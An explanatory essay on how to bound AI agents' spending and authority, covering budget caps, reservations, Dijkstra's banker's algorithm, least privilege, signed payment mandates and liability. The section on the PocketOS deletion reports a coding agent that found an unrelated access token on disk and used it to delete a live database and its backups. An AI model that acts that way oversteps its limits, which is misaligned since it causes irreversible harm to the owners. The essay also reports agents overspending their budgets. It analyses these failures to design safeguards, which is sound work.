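A budget cap limits the total an agent may spend but sets no money aside. If the charity also pays its rent from the account, the agent could have £1,800 left under its cap when the account holds only £500.

The agent could check the balance before each payment, as a bank does when an ordinary cheque arrives. This prevents payments that the balance clearly can't cover, but it doesn't reserve any money either, so the rent may leave the account between the check and the payment.

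A reservation sets an amount aside before a step runs, so that nothing else can use it. Certified cheques, which are more familiar in North America than in England, work this way. The drawer's bank marks the cheque as good and normally takes the full sum out of her available balance straight away. A householder who gives a roofer a certified cheque on Monday therefore can't spend the same money on Tuesday.

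Businesses use card holds when the final price isn't known yet. A hotel might ask a guest's card issuer to hold, or reserve, £300. The guest can no longer spend that money, although it has not gone to the hotel. If her bill comes to £240, the hotel claims that amount and the issuer releases the other £60, which is called settlement. If the hotel never claims anything, the hold eventually lapses.

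*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and uses both a check and a reservation. The check rejects an operation that would exceed the remaining budget, but doesn't set any of the budget aside. The reservation records the most that the operation could use. When the operation ends, the software settles the reservation at the measured amount. If the operation definitely never started, the software releases the whole reservation. If the reply was lost and the operation may have happened, the software counts the maximum as used unless it has a better measurement.

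Agent libOS counts resources such as tool calls, bytes and processor time, but not money. It reserves resources separately for each operation, so an agent can have enough for its current step and nothing for the next one. To be sure of finishing, the agent needs a reservation that covers the whole task.

Even then, the agent has reserved only the money, and the caterer can still take another booking.

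### How a cap leaves a task half done

Caps are still worth having. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system with no spending limit in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, mostly from public bug reports. The cases came from 21 software projects, so the problem is not confined to one badly written product, though the collection cannot show how common it is.

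Most of these bills were for tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which its provider charges for. Ye and Tan tested a token cap on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The agents used 3,461 tokens on average when limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of review, and 34,606 with no token cap and up to six rounds. The capped agents solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, but 70 problems are too few to tell whether that gap is chance or a real loss. The capped agents also received messages about their remaining budget, which may explain part of the reduction in tokens.

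When a programming exercise hits its cap, the only harm is some wasted tokens. A cap can do more harm when the task has outside effects. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1,000 and needs three steps, which turn out to cost 400, 350 and 300. The first two leave 250, so the cap blocks the third. The cap has worked as intended, but it has caused a partial execution in which the user spent 750 on a task that would have cost 1,050 to finish.

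A cap can also fail when several agents share it. Two agents can both check it before either spends, like the two transactions that both read the charity's balance before either changed it. Khan reproduced this fault with agents that checked a shared counter and then spent, and the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Three other designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never exceeded it in 30 trials each.

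### Reserving for the worst case

Suppose the agent's three steps have maximum costs of 400, 350 and 300, all known before it starts. The worst case is 1,050, so a system that guarantees completion has to refuse the task on a budget of 1,000, even if the expected total is 800.

To see what that refusal costs, suppose each step is equally likely to cost its maximum or some lower amount, independently of the others:

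| Step | Lower cost | Maximum cost | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Second | 200 | 350 | 275 |
| Third | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| Total | 550 | 1,050 | 800 |

The budget runs out only if all three steps cost their maximum, which happens one time in eight. The system would therefore refuse a task that would have succeeded seven times in eight.

Whether the refusal is sensible depends on what the finished task is worth. Suppose the first two steps are worthless without the third. An agent that starts anyway spends 762.50 on average, slightly less than 800 because one time in eight it stops at 750 instead of going on to 1,050. If the finished task is worth V, starting is worthwhile when

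⅞V > 762.50,

which means V must be more than about 871. A user who values the task at 1,500 would lose a lot by insisting on a guarantee. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as guests who have already bought train tickets.

The user could avoid the refusal by reserving 1,050 and expecting to get about 250 back. Or, if the first step is harmless on its own or easy to cancel, the agent could run it and then recheck the budget. If that step cost 200, the remaining 800 covers the worst case of 650 for the other two. If it cost 400, only 600 remains, and the agent should ask the user for another 50 before it goes on.

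The maximum also has to allow for repeats. If the first step times out and the system charges the full 400, a reservation of 1,050 still covers the second and third steps, but not a rerun of the first.

Reserving for the worst case ties up money. Khan wrote a program that reserves the most each call to a language model could cost. With its default settings, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. In Khan's example, a business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each would spend about $500 a day and reserve about $3,000. Another setting, which used data from previous calls, lowered the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly before each call almost eliminated the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

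Even the maximum is unreliable for reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer. Providers charge for this working, but Khan found that the usual limit on answer length did not limit it, and so excluded these models from the program's guarantee.

### The banker's algorithm

In the 1960s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra borrowed an idea from banking for a similar problem with programs that share a computer's memory. Two programs may each hold some memory and need more before they can finish. If there isn't enough left for either, both are stuck until someone kills one of them. In *Cooperating sequential processes*, Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace" and rejected any system that might have to kill a program halfway.

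The simplest protection is to run programs together only if their combined maximum needs fit within the total memory. Dijkstra considered this safe but unnecessarily restrictive, because each program would reserve its maximum for as long as it ran.

His alternative imagines a banker who lends from a fixed capital of florins. Each customer states the most she will ever need, borrows in small amounts, and repays everything when her business is done. The banker may keep a customer waiting but must lend her the money eventually. Before making a loan, the banker checks whether all the customers could still finish, one after another, even if each borrowed her stated maximum. If they could, the situation is safe and the banker makes the loan.

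In symbols, call the amount a customer has borrowed her loan and the further amount she may still need her claim. The situation is safe if the customers can be put in an order 1, 2, …, N such that, for every customer i,

claim(i) ≤ cash + loan(1) + … + loan(i − 1).

The right-hand side is the cash the banker has now plus everything the earlier customers will have repaid.

Suppose the banker has 10 units. A holds 4 and may need 8 in all. B holds 2 and may need 9.

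| Situation | A holds | A may still need | B holds | B may still need | Cash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| If B borrows one more | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| If A borrows one more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The current situation is safe because A can borrow the remaining 4 units, finish and return 8, which is enough for B to borrow its last 7.

If B borrows one more unit, only 3 are left. A may still need 4 and B may still need 6, so the banker can no longer promise that either will finish. That loan is unsafe, and B has to wait. But the banker can lend the same unit to A, because A could then finish with the 3 that remain.

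An unsafe situation does not always lead to deadlock, because B might return a unit before asking for another, and everyone could still finish. The banker refuses because nothing guarantees that B will do this.

The test is quick to run because the banker never has to go back and try a different order of customers. In *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, Dijkstra (1982) proved that if one attempt to put the customers in order gets stuck, every attempt will. Dijkstra added that the proof did not mean he was interested again in using the algorithm to schedule programs.

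The algorithm suits things that agents borrow and return, such as test computers or software licences, but not money, which they spend. When a program finishes, its memory is free again, but when the charity's agent finishes booking the room, the venue keeps the £1,200. If A and B were spending their units, B could never use anything A had spent. The only safe rule would be to have enough cash for all the remaining claims at once. Here those claims total 11 units, and only 4 are in cash. For money, the rule that Dijkstra found too restrictive is therefore the right one, except that any unused part of a reservation comes back.

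Customers must also know their maximum needs in advance. An agent that cannot predict its needs might name a very high figure to be safe, but if it claims everything the banker has, other customers may have to wait until it finishes. If the figure is too low, the agent may reach its limit and have to stop halfway. The IMS database ran into a related difficulty when predicting which data each transaction would use.

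Waiting also does more harm outside a computer. A program that waits for memory loses only time, but an agent that waits an hour for money may also lose the room it had on hold.

### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum works without an accurate estimate because it can undo a transaction that runs out of budget. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can also run programs. Each operation in a program uses some gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. The person who submits a transaction sets the most gas it may use and the price she is willing to pay per unit.

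The network first takes enough from her account to pay for the whole limit. If the transaction uses less gas than the limit, she gets the difference back, as with a card hold. If it runs out of gas, the network reverses the transaction's changes to the ledger but keeps the fee for the gas used.

Suppose a program needs 130,000 units of gas, at a price of 20 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit. With a limit of 150,000, the network takes 0.003 ether at the start and returns the unused 0.0004. With a limit of 100,000, the program runs out of gas, and the user pays 0.002 ether even though the program changes nothing.

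The transaction's intended effects are all or nothing, but the user still pays for gas if it fails. There is an exception when one program calls another and the second runs out of the gas the first gave it. The network then reverses only the second program's changes, and the first can continue. In that case, the whole transaction is all or nothing only if the first program responds by failing too.

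Ethereum can do this because every change it has to reverse is in its own ledger. Cordon, the closest to it of the agent systems described earlier, can throw away an agent's private copy of the files, but the user still pays for the tokens. If the agent had already paid a venue, throwing away the copy would not bring the money back.

### Computing budgets and money

The charity's agent uses tokens when it compares menus and the charity's money when it pays a caterer. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens under an internal budget, for the model's own computation, and the money under an external budget, for what the agent's actions use up in the outside world. External budgets also cover resources such as time and storage space.

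An agent can run out of tokens while it has plenty of money, or the reverse. It may have paid for the room and have £1,800 left for lunch, then hit its token limit while it is still comparing caterers. The charity would be left with a room and no food because the agent lacked a few pence worth of computing.

Ye and Tan give each agent separate limits for tokens, tool calls, rounds of work, time and outside spending, and stop it when it reaches any of them. Each limit prevents a different kind of waste, but also adds another way for a task to end halfway. Before the first payment, the system should therefore check every budget the rest of the task depends on.

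It should also keep back enough to clean up if the task fails. If the venue charges £200 to cancel, the charity must still have £200. If the agent finds that the charity can't afford lunch, it also needs enough tokens left to cancel the room, unless ordinary software can do that.

The two budgets also differ when a task is aborted. A refund may recover much of the money, but the tokens already used can't be recovered. A promise that the user will pay nothing if the task fails can therefore cover only the external budget, unless the company running the agent pays for the computing.

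### Predicting what a task will cost

A firm quote from a caterer is a good maximum, but token use is much harder to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 500 real software repairs, with eight models and four runs per model on each repair. For the same repair and model, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to thirty times as much in extreme cases.

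The researchers also asked each model to look at the code and predict how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and every model tended to guess too low. Two of the older models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair.

Experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a programmer also predicted token use poorly. About 7% of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

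*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) trains a low-compute probe to predict a coding task's cost, so the agent doesn't have to. It also found that a carefully written description made some tasks substantially cheaper. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited the number of tool calls instead of tokens, because they considered it often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance.

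A single estimate at the start also leaves out what the agent learns along the way. Lin and colleagues asked for a new estimate at every turn. They tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a set of research questions, software repairs, and a simulated business with costs, time and warehouse space to manage. They recorded each model's complete attempts, then replayed each attempt up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that the task had become impossible.

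When the ranges missed, they were too low more often than too high in all 20 pairings of model and environment. In the best pairing, the true figure fell inside the range about half the time. Being good at a task did not make a model much better at predicting the task's cost.

A system that reserves whatever the agent asks for would therefore tend to reserve too little. Adding a fixed margin might help, but the margin needed would depend on the kind of task. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate costs in one environment and tested them in another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

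### Knowing when to stop

An agent that underestimates how much of its budget a task will need could limit the damage by noticing early that it will fail. The models in Lin and colleagues' tests usually noticed late. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They began to predict failure much more often only in the last fifth of the attempt.

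The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each attempt had stopped the first time the model called it impossible:

| Model | Failed attempts stopped early | Tokens saved on failed attempts | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
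| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column shows how often a model output "impossible" at a turn in an attempt that later succeeded. These false alarms would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The savings look surprisingly large for models that recognise failure late. This is probably partly because the rule acts on the first warning, even if the model would have returned to an optimistic answer at the next turn. The figures come from recorded attempts, so they do not show how agents would behave if they were told that a pessimistic answer would end the task.

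Stopping early is an easy choice in a puzzle, where abandoning an attempt has no further consequences. After the charity has paid for the room, the agent has to weigh the chance of finding an affordable caterer against the £200 cancellation fee. The same warning would be much more useful before the first payment, but the agent has the least evidence then.

Telling an agent how much budget it has left helps. Liu and colleagues gave agents a set of hard research questions, with up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6% correctly without a running count of its remaining budget and 14.6% with one. Part of the reason was that agents without the count tended to give up while they still had budget left.

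But agents can overspend even when they are told their budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, gave two small models their remaining budget at every turn. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model finished 37% of its tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training with penalties for overspending made the models succeed more often and overspend less often, but no method kept them within budget every time. Models trained with the harshest penalty generally had the fewest overruns, but they also solved fewer tasks within budget than models trained with some milder ones. A payment limit should therefore be enforced by software that the agent cannot overrule.

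### Dividing a budget among agents

Large tasks often involve several agents, and each needs a share of the budget. Ye and Tan call their main rule a conservation law. If agent j uses cⱼ of a resource and the total budget for it is B, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

One proposal is to hold back 10% to 15% of the budget for surprises and divide the rest among the agents, either equally or in proportion to how difficult each agent's part looks. When an agent finishes, its unused share returns to a common pool.

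Suppose a coordinating agent has the charity's £3,000. It keeps £300 in reserve, gives £1,200 to a venue agent and gives £1,500 to a catering agent. The venue agent books a room for £1,200. If lunch costs £1,700, the catering agent can take £200 from the reserve and the workshop goes ahead. If the only caterer wants £2,100, the catering agent is £300 short even with the whole reserve. The agents have obeyed the conservation law, but the charity has paid for a room and can't afford lunch. To prevent that, the coordinator would have to hold both shares until it had both prices.

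In 50 trials with three agents, Ye and Tan reported no violations of the law, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total budget. However, this limits actual spending only if every agent stays within its allowance, and one agent used 56,000 tokens from an allowance of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system received the token count for a call only after the call had ended, so it could block the next call but not the one that exceeded the allowance.

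A payment is easier to control than a token count, because the agent usually knows the price before it pays. Software can compare a £2,100 payment with a £1,800 balance and refuse it before any money moves.

Allowances also need protection against double counting. If a coordinator with a budget of 1,000 lets each of two agents spend 1,000, together they can spend 2,000. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that prevents this by subtracting the allowance for delegated work from the delegating agent's own budget. An agent with 1,000 that gives away 400 has 600 left. If an agent has a limit on something, it also cannot give another agent an unlimited allowance for it.

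An early version had a bug in this subtraction. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 1,000 could hand over −500 and end up with

1,000 − (−500) = 1,500.

It had created 500 units of budget by giving away a negative amount. The same version also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults, and amounts must now be finite and at least zero. Concordat stops a run when any limited amount reaches zero, and it limits the length of the model's next response to the tokens that remain. But it has no data on model prices, so the program that uses it has to report any spending in dollars.

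Khan tries to prevent double counting even earlier, before the program runs, by using a programming language whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it over. The shared counter with a lock did just as well in Khan's trials, but only because the programmer had remembered to add the lock.

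## Paying only from the named account

A £3,000 limit restricts how much the charity's agent may spend, but not which account the money comes from. If the charity keeps one account for events and another for wages, an agent that can reach both could pay for the workshop from the wages account without exceeding its limit.

A cheque names the one account it is to be paid from. Similarly, an AI agent should use only the credentials and resources someone has granted for its current task, even if it can access others. A credential is anything that gives its holder access to an account or service, such as a card number or a password. The rule therefore covers powers as well as money, because an agent could use a password it wasn't granted for the task to delete a database without spending anything.

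### Least privilege

Computer scientists have recommended something similar since the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it least privilege, meaning that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate. If only two programs can write to the wages file, only those two need checking when the file is wrong.

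The principle does not imply that anyone is dishonest. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline clerk who can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. The airline might not let him print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for it has to go to a manager.

Least privilege limits what an agent can access, but some agents need access to a lot. If the charity's agent also runs the payroll, it needs both accounts, and least privilege alone doesn't determine which one it should use for a particular invoice.

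### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a program in this position. Tymshare, which sold computer time, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there.

A customer could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging information. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in SYSX. He had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

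Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its customer, and no way to show which it was using. It should have used the operators' authority only for the statistics and the customer's only for the debugging file.

The charity's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the treasurer asks it to pay a caterer's invoice for £1,700, and the invoice gives the number of the wages account as the account to debit, whether as a trick or through a typing error. The agent copies the number into its payment request. The bank checks only whether the agent may use the wages account, finds that it may, and pays, even though the caterer had no right to choose the account.

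One could add a rule against paying caterers from the wages account, but someone would have to foresee every bad combination. Hardy's colleagues tried adding rules, and when he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to express. His colleagues then let the compiler declare which authority it was using for each request. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

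Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a resource and give permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for his own file instead of typing its name. He could not hand over one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

In the charity's case, the treasurer would attach a capability for the events account to her request, and the payment tool would have no field for an account number, so the number on the invoice would have no effect. A language model that also held the payroll capability might still be persuaded to use it, whereas Hardy's compiler would follow fixed code when choosing a capability. Running the workshop task separately, with access only to the events account, would be safer.

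### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Cursor was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder's account. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting and recreating a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. This required an access token, a credential for software, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains, but Railway, the company that hosted the database, had given the token authority over everything, including deletions. The founder said that Railway had never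 warned him about this.

The deletion also destroyed the backups on the volume. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirmed that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's system had carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for an ordinary script. PocketOS and Railway each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement on these points is good evidence. Only the founder's account supports the claim about the token's intended purpose.

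Railway recovered the data and changed its API to hold deletions for 48 hours, as its website dashboard already did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Railway appears to accept some of the blame in its post.

Whatever the model decided, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, or Railway could have prevented it by offering a token that worked only for domains. A spending limit would not have helped. With the 48-hour delay, an agent with the wrong token can still order a deletion, but the owner has two days to notice.

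Hardy's compiler misused authority that its operators had given it, whereas the PocketOS agent went looking for authority that nobody had given it for the task. The agent was more like an employee who takes a signed blank cheque from a colleague's drawer to buy stamps. Capabilities would not have helped if PocketOS had left them just as easy to find, because anyone who finds a bearer token can use it.

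### Cards made for agents

Payment companies have started to give agents their own cards. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards that cover anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. In October 2026 the payments processor FIS Global called for virtual cards (card numbers without a physical card) made specifically for agents. According to Cross's *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (2026), each would have a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date.

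The charity could give its agent one card that works only at the venue, for up to £1,200, and another that works only at the chosen caterer, for up to £1,800. Someone who stole the venue card's number could use it only to book a room there.

Cross also reported that Walmart planned to introduce "Agent Profiles" in November, which would let customers cap an agent's spending or approve each purchase. Those settings control how much an agent can spend and whether it can make a purchase, but not where the money comes from. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab had been stricter, letting outside agents read account information but not move funds.

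OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which appeared in November 2026, has the user approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, considers this little more than "a faster checkout button" and expects users to come to approve the original instruction instead of each purchase.

The card industry is still working on common rules for that. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International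 to make their agent systems compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Visa released a new version of its agent wallet in November (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, a set of rules that lets shops and payment companies check what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The user gives permission in a mandate, a digitally signed record that nobody can alter without detection. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

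A mandate is open while it contains only limits, and closed once it refers to a particular purchase. The sample records in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* follow a user who wants a pair of limited-edition trainers and won't be present when the agent buys them:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. They allow one pair of the trainers, from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour.
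2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model, shows the user these limits. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. The agent fills a basket at the shop, which sends back a signed checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates. They refer to this exact checkout, and the payment mandate specifies $199, the shop and a card ending in 4242.
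5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the service that holds the user's cards. The credential provider compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The agent passes that credential to the shop along with the checkout mandates. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits and asks its payment processor to take the money.
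7. The processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software makes all the checks. The table shows who should stop the agent if it departs from the sample mandates:

| What the agent tries | Who should stop it |
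|---|---|
| Paying $205 | The credential provider |
| Buying from another shop | The credential provider, and the other shop |
| Buying different trainers for $199 | The shop |
| Buying the same trainers twice | Software that controls the agent's signing key; the credential provider may also refuse |
| Using another of the user's cards | The credential provider, but only if it has separately restricted the agent's cards |

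Although AP2 closely resembles a cheque, it doesn't require the user to name the account that pays. A user can restrict a payment mandate to particular cards or accounts, but the sample's open mandate doesn't include this restriction. The agent supplies the card when it closes the mandate. A user who wants the equivalent of the account rule has to add the restriction.

An open mandate is safer to leave on a disk than the Railway token was, because a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the signing key of the agent it was made for. The mandate also expires, and AP2 recommends making its lifetime as short as the task allows.

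AP2 does not make a group of purchases atomic. Its rule for matching items to a mandate doesn't allow the agent to split one open checkout mandate across several checkouts. The charity would therefore need separate mandates for the venue and the caterer, and AP2 would not stop the agent from completing one purchase and then failing at the other.

### Within the limit but outside the instructions

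An agent can pay from the right account, stay within its budget and still buy something it had no authority to buy. In an example from PYMNTS, a company approves renewing a contract with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from another supplier, accepting it would save money but fall outside the approval.

The charity's treasurer might have chosen a £1,700 caterer because it can handle a guest's nut allergy. If an agent switches to a £1,500 caterer, the new one may not be able to. This is easy to prevent, because a card or mandate restricted to the approved caterer would block the payment.

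In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirmation call for outgoing payments. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same idea for computers, comparing it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so that no single mistake or deception is enough to open it. A company loses this protection if it lets one agent both prepare a payment and give the second approval.

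Wagman describes a harder case, in which a user asks her agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. Every payment is authorised, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

A list of approved merchants would not have helped, since the airline and the hotel might both have been on it. Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities and acceptable compromises, and when the agent must ask the user, such as before booking anything nonrefundable.

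AP2 could accommodate some of this. It lets people define new kinds of limits, but each needs a procedure that ordinary software can follow to decide whether a purchase complies. Travel dates are easy to check, and so is whether a fare is refundable, if the airline's checkout states the fare conditions. A requirement like "somewhere the children will enjoy" is hard to check, though it may be what the family cares about most.

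Another weakness is that the agent drafts the limits that the user signs. If it has misunderstood the weekend, the mandate will contain the wrong dates, and the wrong flights will pass every later check. The user could notice the mistake on the approval screen, but she might not, since volunteers in the earlier experiment trusted flawed plans.

### Who bears the loss

Wagman lists five parties who might have to pay for the ruined holiday: the user, whose instructions may have been vague; the AI provider, whose model misread them; the merchant, whose agent may have pushed for worse terms; the platform that ranked the options; and the payment provider. In November 2026, Wagman wrote that there was no rule for choosing among them.

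Bankers and politicians have raised the same problem. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet". The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster asked in June 2026 whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent.

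It is unclear who bears the loss by default. Cross reports that merchants currently bear it when an agent's purchase is disputed, under card rules written for human buyers. But in the United States, a consumer who has given an agent access to her account may be liable for its mistakes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that the type of card also matters, since credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

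On that panel, at a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, which would give them a reason to improve it. In an article on AP2, PayPal instead ties accountability to parties "such as the user, merchant or the issuer", the issuer being the bank behind the card. PayPal's examples do not include the company that built the agent.

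Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry set a precedent when it introduced chip cards. It made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave everyone a reason to upgrade.

Under this test, if the signed mandate in the caterer example named the £1,700 caterer and the credential provider released money to another one, the credential provider should pay, because a simple comparison would have caught the error. If the treasurer told the agent which caterer to use and the agent left the name out of the mandate, the AI provider has the weaker case, though it could reply that the treasurer signed the draft. If she never mentioned a particular caterer, the charity should probably bear the loss.

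AP2's signed records would help separate these cases, since they show what the user approved and what the shop and the credential provider received. They do not show what the user told the agent beforehand, and AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will settle the matter, because each would prefer someone else to take the loss.

### When the money is in another account

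A strict rule about which account to pay from can make a task fail for no good reason. Suppose the workshop costs £2,900, the events account holds £2,500 and the charity has £10,000 in a reserve account. An agent that may use only the events account has to give up, although the charity can easily afford the workshop.

Bank customers have the same problem, and one solution is a standing instruction, in which the customer tells her bank in advance to move money from her savings whenever her current account would otherwise fall short. A cheque still draws only on the current account, and the bank does not have to guess whether she would mind using her savings.

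The treasurer could tell the bank to move up to £500 from the reserve account, once, for the workshop. The agent would need £400 of that, so the workshop could go ahead. If the only available caterer charged £2,100, the total would be £3,300 and the events account would be £800 short. The bank would refuse the transfer because £800 is over the limit, and the agent would have to go back to the treasurer. The transfer should happen before the agent pays for the room.

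Another solution is to name several sources at the start. One AP2 example lets the agent pay by card or through UPI, India's instant-payment system. This is simpler to arrange, but the agent then chooses between the sources. With a standing transfer, the bank's software follows a fixed rule and the agent never gets access to the reserve account. The difference hardly matters for someone with two ordinary cards, but matters a lot when the second account holds £10,000.

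The limit on the transfer is essential. If the bank topped up the events account whenever it ran low, the agent could spend the whole reserve without drawing on it directly.

The same approach works for powers. PocketOS could have set up a service that gave the agent a new credential on request, valid for an hour and only in the staging environment. The agent could then have fixed its credential problem without searching the disk. If it had asked for access to the live database, the service would have refused and the agent would have had to stop, which would only have delayed a test task.

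Stopping when the named account fails can sometimes do more harm than paying from another. If an agent looks after a clinic's online booking system and the card that pays for hosting expires overnight, patients may be unable to book in the morning, even though the agent has access to another of the clinic's cards. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a warning to examine the design carefully, since they did not regard the principles as absolute rules. The clinic can do that in advance by naming a second card for hosting bills and setting a limit on it, but the agent should not make the exception itself.

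## Workflows that cannot be made atomic

An agent can have a valid approval, enough money and the right account, and still leave its task half done. Holding back a task's effects until it commits prevents some of these failures, but many tasks include steps that no system can hold back as a group.

### Four obstacles

1. Some effects are irreversible. Nobody can unsend an email.
2. The services may be independent. A venue and a caterer might both offer free cancellation, but neither will make its booking conditional on the other's.
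3. The outcome of a step may be unknown. After a timeout, an agent cannot tell whether its payment went through, even if the payment was the whole task.
4. Stopping may itself do harm. If an agent is moving a clinic to a new booking system and has already switched off the old one, patients cannot book until it finishes.

A task can face one of these without the others. The clinic's agent could reverse every step, but its patients could still suffer if someone pressed "stop" at the wrong moment, even if nothing broke.

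### An invoice that times out

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer, using a separate service for each step. Suppose the agent sends a request to create a £480 invoice at 10:00:00 and has no reply by 10:00:30, when its software reports a timeout.

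The request may have got lost, it may have worked although the reply got lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent sees the same timeout in each case. It could send the request again, give up, or search for the invoice and send the request again only if it finds nothing:

| What happened to the request | Send again | Give up | Search, then send again if nothing is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| It got lost | One invoice | No invoice | One invoice |
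| It worked, but the reply got lost | Two invoices | One invoice that nobody knows about | One invoice |
| It is still on its way | Two invoices | One invoice that nobody knows about | Two invoices |

Giving up can be less cautious than it looks, because it can leave the company with an invoice in one system and a record in another that lists the customer as unbilled. A colleague who trusts the record may then bill her again.

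Searching for the invoice first is better, but it fails when the original request is still on its way. The agent searches at 10:00:40, correctly finds no invoice and sends a second request. The original request goes through at 10:01:30, and the records now show that the customer owes £960.

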